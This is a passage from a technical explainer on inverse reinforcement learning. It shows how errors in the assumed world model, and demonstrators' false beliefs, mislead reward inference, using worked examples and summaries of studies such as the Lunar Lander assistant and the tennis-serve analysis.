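The decision in the second row is just as wrong as the one in the first, since the player should refuse the bet and instead gets the worst available result. But the mistake lowers the player's average reward only slightly. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, an error of one percentage point in the coin's assumed probability changes the average value of the bet by at most 0.02, and can therefore reverse only preferences weaker than that. The third player has a stronger preference, so the error doesn't change that player's decision.

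Both kinds of theorem can be true because the bounds limit the absolute amount of reward lost through an error in τ, whereas the STARC distance ignores scale. When the best and worst policies differ little in reward, a small error can lose that entire difference. An engineer who rescales inferred rewards to lie between −1 and 1 gets an absolute guarantee, but the inferred preferences may still be reversed.

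Which measure is better depends on what else is at stake. Dividing the seat-belt driver's rewards by a million makes the annoyance of the belt −0.000001 and a crash without it −1. Ignoring the 1-in-100,000 chance of a crash and leaving the belt off then lowers the expected reward by 0.000009 per trip. This is tiny compared with a crash but nine times the annoyance of wearing the belt, and the decision is bad by any reasonable standard. The absolute measure is more suitable when an agent faces many decisions and the important ones involve rewards near the maximum, because errors in choices between options of similar value then matter little. A bound in units of the largest reward is not much help if the whole task consists of such choices, or if someone wants to know what the demonstrator prefers in one particular case.

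### Correcting the model after inference

Suppose the workshop learner returns the reward of 42.4, 1 and −200 and also plans with its assumed breakdown rate of 25%. It then runs the machine fast, as the operator does, because the error in planning cancels the error in inference. If the owner then measures the breakdown rate properly and changes it to 26% in the planner, the machine runs slow and loses about half its value. Any rate above about 25.7% would have this effect.

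A more accurate model can therefore make the outcome worse if the owner keeps the old reward. The owner should infer the reward again with the corrected model, which is enough if the operator is Boltzmann-rational.

In Viano and colleagues' own analysis of reward transfer, where the learner infers a reward with one model and plans with another, the bound likewise gains a term that grows with the square root of the distance between the two models. This term also grows roughly with the square root of the size of the learned reward, whereas the only reward in the earlier bound was the true one. They conclude that this approach cannot ensure good performance when the expert's dynamics are unknown. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model that is invariant to S′-redistribution can guarantee the correct optimal policies after such a change in dynamics, even if it was exactly right during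 inference, as the slippery grid illustrated.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a reward as ε-transferable to a set of transition functions if planning with it loses at most ε of the true reward under every one of them. The paper tries to recover such a reward by observing several experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics. Because ε is again an absolute loss, an ε-transferable reward can still reverse a weak preference.

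### Comparing outcomes instead of watching choices

A learner can also ask people which of two recorded episodes they prefer. This avoids much of the problem because people judge what happened rather than a gamble over what might happen. In the coin example, the learner could show the player one bet that landed heads and another that landed tails. A player with rewards of 1 for heads and 0 for tails prefers the first, while one with rewards of −49 and 50 prefers the second, so the comparison distinguishes the two reward functions without any assumption about the coin.

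The transition function matters again if the learner cannot see the state, as in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, posted in June 2026. There the learner uses an estimated model to turn noisy observations into a belief (a probability for each hidden state). It then explains people's preferences by the rewards of the states it believes they saw.

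The paper's bound on the reward error has three parts. The sampling error disappears as people make more comparisons, but the error from the inexact model remains. The third part comes from regularisation, which keeps the estimate stable when the recorded episodes are too similar to reveal every aspect of the reward. Like Hong and colleagues' likelihood bound, the bound applies to the reward the learner actually returns, not just to some reward it could have returned.

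The difficulty is that errors in the belief can accumulate, since the model adds a new error at every step. The paper controls this with a mixing condition, which requires the world to forget its past quickly enough. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. An overlap of 1 means identical distributions and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The condition is

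α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

and the expected error in the belief after t steps is then at most (1 − α^t)/(1 − α) times the limit on the error from a single step.

For the workshop machine, the overlap κ_P between the next states is 0.75, because a working machine that runs fast has a 75% chance of working an hour later and a broken one is certain to be working by then. If the observations overlap by half, α is 0.25 × 2.5 = 0.625, and the accumulated error never exceeds 2.7 times the single-step limit. On a large grid, an agent in one corner and an agent in the middle cannot reach the same square in one step, so κ_P is 0 and α is at least 1. The guarantee then does not apply, even though a learner with good observations might still track the agent well.

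## Demonstrators who misjudge how their world works

In most of the examples so far, the demonstrator understood the world and the learner was mistaken, but the demonstrator can also be the one who is mistaken. Suppose someone wants to warm a cold house to 20 degrees and sets the thermostat to 28 because they think a higher setting heats the house faster. With most heating systems it doesn't, since the boiler runs at the same power until the house reaches the set temperature. If the learner has a correct model of the heating and assumes that the person does too, it will infer that the person likes the house at 28 degrees.

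This is formally the same mismatch as before. τ2, the transition function that produced the behaviour, is here the one the demonstrator believes in. τ1 is the true transition function, and τ3 usually equals τ1 because we want to know what the demonstrator would prefer in the real world. Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to any two different transition functions, whichever is true, so even a tiny false belief rules out a guarantee better than 0.5. Hong and colleagues' more favourable bound also covers false beliefs if the learner has only a few well-identified parameters to fit.

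The slippery grid is an example of this if the ground is actually firm and a demonstrator with the diagonal reward keeps trying to move right because it expects to slip.

A learner with the wrong breakdown rate can correct it by counting breakdowns, but counting doesn't reveal what the operator believes. Copying the demonstrator is also less useful than before, because an exact copy repeats the demonstrator's mistakes.

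### A cautious operator or a misinformed one

Suppose the workshop operator believes that running the machine fast breaks it 60% of the time, but the true rate is 25%. As in the first version of the example, a fast hour earns 3.2 unless the machine breaks, a slow hour earns 1, breakdowns and repairs earn 0, and γ is 0.8. Given this belief, the operator's Q-values are 5 for slow and 4.8 for fast. A Boltzmann-rational operator with β = 1 therefore runs the machine fast 45% of the time, compared with 73% for one who knows the true rate.

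The learner sees only the 45%. The table shows what it would infer about a successful fast hour if it knew the other rewards.

| Assumed belief about the breakdown rate | Inferred reward for a successful fast hour | Better speed at the true rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | Slow |
| 25% | 1.33 | Slow |
| 50% | 2.40 | Fast |
| 60% | 3.20 | Fast |
| 80% | 7.20 | Fast |

Every row fits the behaviour exactly. A learner that assumes the operator knows the true rate picks the second row and concludes that speed isn't worth the risk. If an owner therefore runs the machine slow, a working machine is worth 5 instead of 10 under the operator's true reward.

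A learner can sometimes learn more about the reward from a demonstrator with a false belief than from one with an accurate belief, if it knows about the false belief. Suppose a machine never breaks and earns 1 in a slow hour and 1.2 in a fast hour. An operator who knows this runs it fast 55% of the time, however unpleasant repairs would be. An operator who wrongly believes that each fast hour has a 10% chance of breaking the machine runs it fast 53% of the time if an hour of repair earns 0, and 34% of the time if it earns −10. The learner can therefore infer something about the reward for repair only from the mistaken operator's behaviour.

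*Human irrationality* reports the same effect for several kinds of irrational behaviour. In all three of its simulated environments, some kinds and amounts of irrationality led to better reward inference than rational behaviour, as long as the learner had the right model in each case. The paper also proves that some irrational behaviour is arbitrarily more informative than rational behaviour, as measured by mutual information (how much seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the reward).

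This advantage disappears if the learner wrongly assumes that the operator is well informed. It would attribute the 34% to a reward of 0.32 for a fast hour, and would choose the slower speed for a machine that never breaks. *Human irrationality* argues that learning how people are irrational is probably easier than making them act rationally. That may be true, but the learner can't learn this from the behaviour it is trying to interpret.

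### Why one policy cannot reveal both beliefs and rewards

In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy has 10 × 3 = 30 free numbers. The transition function has 40 × 9 = 360, even before we count any rewards, because it gives a distribution over 10 next states for each of the 40 state-action pairs. Rawat and Rust make the same argument for environments of any size.

The count suggests that observed behaviour doesn't determine beliefs, and the economists' formula for recovering rewards from a policy proves it. The formula gives a reward for any transition function τ, and someone with that reward who believes τ and follows the maximal causal entropy model with α = σ will behave exactly as observed. So every possible belief fits the observed behaviour under some reward. Fixing one action's reward in every state leaves exactly one such reward for each belief, but doesn't rule out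 any beliefs. Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a preference for simplicity is not enough to identify the true combination of beliefs and rewards. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including any false beliefs. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

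By this measure, some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants only to do exactly what they do at every moment. Another is that they want the exact opposite and always fail. A third is that they want nothing and just happen to act this way. Written as a program, each needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. Any other explanation must also generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter. A correct account of a real person would have to include their actual wishes and their particular mistakes, and would probably be longer.

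The theorem allows much stranger planners than a person with false beliefs, but false beliefs alone cause a similar problem. Someone who keeps pressing "right" on the firm grid may like going right, or may like going left and believe the buttons are reversed. The second explanation is only slightly longer, but a learner that selects the shorter one will always infer that the person likes going right, even when the person has confused the buttons.

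New evidence can help when simplicity doesn't. In the workshop, someone could tell the operator the true breakdown rate. If the operator accepts it and starts running the machine fast 73% of the time, the reward for a successful fast hour must be 3.20. If that share rises only to 62%, the reward must be 2.40.

### Putting a prior on beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and amount of choice noise together. It also infers whether the person discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether they foresee their own changes of mind. The learner starts with a uniform prior over each of these properties and calculates the probability of every combination, given the person's actions.

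In one of their examples, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café that avoids a donut shop but passes a closed noodle shop. The person may have wanted to avoid the temptation of donuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. If the learner thinks the person expected the shop to be open, it infers that they like noodles. If it thinks they knew the shop was closed, it can't tell from the route whether they like noodles. A mistaken belief that the shop is open concerns the current state of the world, but it has the same effect as a false τ2 until the person arrives, because they expect walking to the shop to lead to a meal.

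Evans and colleagues could not check the learner's conclusions against a true answer, so they compared them with the judgments of human volunteers. Forty people wrote explanations for the route past the noodle shop, and 31 explained why someone had gone to a donut shop when another was closer. In both cases, the volunteers' three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the learner's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people who knew that the person's beliefs were accurate and had seen that person choose the café before rated temptation highest.

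A third experiment tested whether people infer preferences just by counting choices. In it, a person went to a donut shop twice and to the vegetarian café once, by the long route. Of 50 volunteers, 54% inferred that the person preferred the café, and the model assigned this a probability of 59%. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. The volunteers' 54% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split, although it suggests that many people look beyond the most frequent choice. Human judges may also make the same mistakes as the model, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard of comparison.

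A uniform prior treats a wildly false belief as no less likely than an accurate one. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that the expert's beliefs are probably close to the truth. Their learner chooses a reward and a believed transition function τ̂ to maximise the average of

log P(a | s) + λ log τ̂(s′ | s, a)

over the recorded steps. The first term measures how well the reward and the belief together explain the expert's actions. The second measures how well the belief predicts what actually happened next, and λ sets how accurate the learner expects the expert to be.

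If the learner places no limits on the reward, every belief can explain the actions equally well, so the second term alone determines the choice of belief, however small λ is. In the workshop, the learner would conclude that the operator believes the true rate of 25% and would infer the wrong reward, 1.33. The method can therefore detect a false belief only if something else restricts the reward.

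Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid where the expert walked from one corner to the opposite one. The learner saw 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each and assumed that the reward depended only on the square. With a weak prior (λ = 0.001), it assigned high rewards to squares far from the goal. It also inferred that the expert believed diagonal moves were possible, which the grid does not allow, and most of these moves led towards the goal. An action can be explained by a higher reward or by a belief that the action leads somewhere better, and a weak prior does little to separate the two. With λ at 0.5 or 10, only squares near the goal received high rewards, and illegal moves became rarer in the inferred beliefs.

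Wei and colleagues also tested the method on three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, using 10 expert demonstrations and three alternative sets of additional data for each robot. Their two algorithms outperformed earlier ones in six of the nine combinations of robot and dataset and came very close to the best in two more. The researchers attribute this to a side effect of a strong prior. The learner must keep its model accurate where it has data, but elsewhere it trains its policy against pessimistic dynamics, which makes the policy less likely to rely on the model's errors.

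These scores measure how well the learned policy controls the robots, not whether the inferred beliefs or rewards are right. The tests also included no experts with known false beliefs, so they support the prior mainly in cases where it is roughly true. In the thermostat example, a strong prior would lead us back to concluding that the person likes 28 degrees. Wei and colleagues leave the search for priors suited to biased human demonstrators to future work.

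### Learning beliefs when the goal is known

A learner that already knows the reward can infer the demonstrator's beliefs from their behaviour. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first observed a user on tasks with known goals and estimated what the user believed about the controls. They then used this estimate to interpret the user's behaviour on tasks with unknown goals.

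In the first stage, the algorithm fits one believed transition function shared by all tasks and a separate soft Q-function for each task. The Q-functions must make the user's actions likely and satisfy the soft Bellman equation under the known rewards and believed transitions.

One task is not enough, because the algorithm may then explain the user's actions by inferring that the user believes they lead straight to the target. Counting unknowns gives a rough estimate of how many tasks are needed. With 10 states and 4 actions, each known reward yields a policy with 30 free numbers, so determining the 360 unknowns in the user's believed dynamics takes at least 12 tasks. For the 7-by-7 grid that Reddy and colleagues used, the same calculation gives 64 tasks, but the grid has only 49 possible targets.

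They therefore also tried restricting the user's beliefs. The user may confuse the buttons, but must expect each one to behave like one of the real buttons or a random mixture of them. This reduces the number of unknowns from 9,408 to 588, and by the same count four tasks could be enough.

The simulated users had scrambled beliefs about the controls, so a user who pressed "left" might move down. The estimates of these beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew. The restriction helped when users had the same confusion on every square, but its effect varied when the confusion changed from square to square.

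Reddy and colleagues then tried to learn rewards from users who had the same confusion everywhere. Standard maximal causal entropy inference failed under the assumption that the users understood the controls, but it recovered accurate rewards with the beliefs from the first stage. An algorithm that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as the ambiguity between beliefs and rewards would suggest.

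They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known goals. Players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm's best explanation for their actions was that they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. A computer assistant then used this inferred belief to work out where a player expected each button press to take the spacecraft, and pressed the button that would bring it closest to that point under the real physics.

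Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it, and the order varied. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. They also switched between actions faster, making 84 actions per minute instead of 18.

The study is good evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that players held this belief. A player who knows how fast the spacecraft falls but reacts too slowly would also seem to act as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the true dynamics but use a simplified version because planning with the full one is too hard. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped players whatever they believed. Since the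 experimenters knew the goals, the study did not test whether the estimated beliefs would help a learner infer an unknown reward from human players.

### What tennis players believe about their serves

In professional sport, researchers can study people outside the laboratory whose goal is known. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied how top players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. They assumed that servers want to win and estimated what servers must believe about each direction for their choices to make sense: the probability that a serve lands in and the probability of winning the rally if it does.

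They chose these probabilities to explain both the servers' choices and the recorded outcomes of the serves. This is similar to Wei and colleagues' method with λ = 1, but with a known reward. They then compared these probabilities with ones they had estimated without assuming that the servers chose well. A large difference suggests that the server has misjudged their chances.

Anderson and colleagues concluded that top players serve suboptimally mainly because they hold false beliefs, and much less because they plan badly. They calculated that the best response to the actual probabilities would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would not adapt, though they expect that a receiver eventually would.

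Even with a known goal, the inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the learner assumes the server plans. If servers plan for the whole service game, their choices imply very pessimistic beliefs. Nadal's choices imply that he expected to win only 64% of his service games against Roger Federer, when he actually won 79%. If servers consider only the current point, the implied figure is 81%. By a standard measure of fit, planning for the whole game was the best explanation for only one of the ten main pairings of server and receiver. Planning for the current point was best for four, planning for a single serve for three, and a purely statistical description of the server's choices for the other two.

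The assumption that servers care only about winning is more plausible than most assumptions about human goals, but it can be wrong. A server with a sore shoulder may avoid a direction because serving there hurts. A learner that has no uncertainty about the goal would wrongly attribute this choice to a false belief about the chance of winning.
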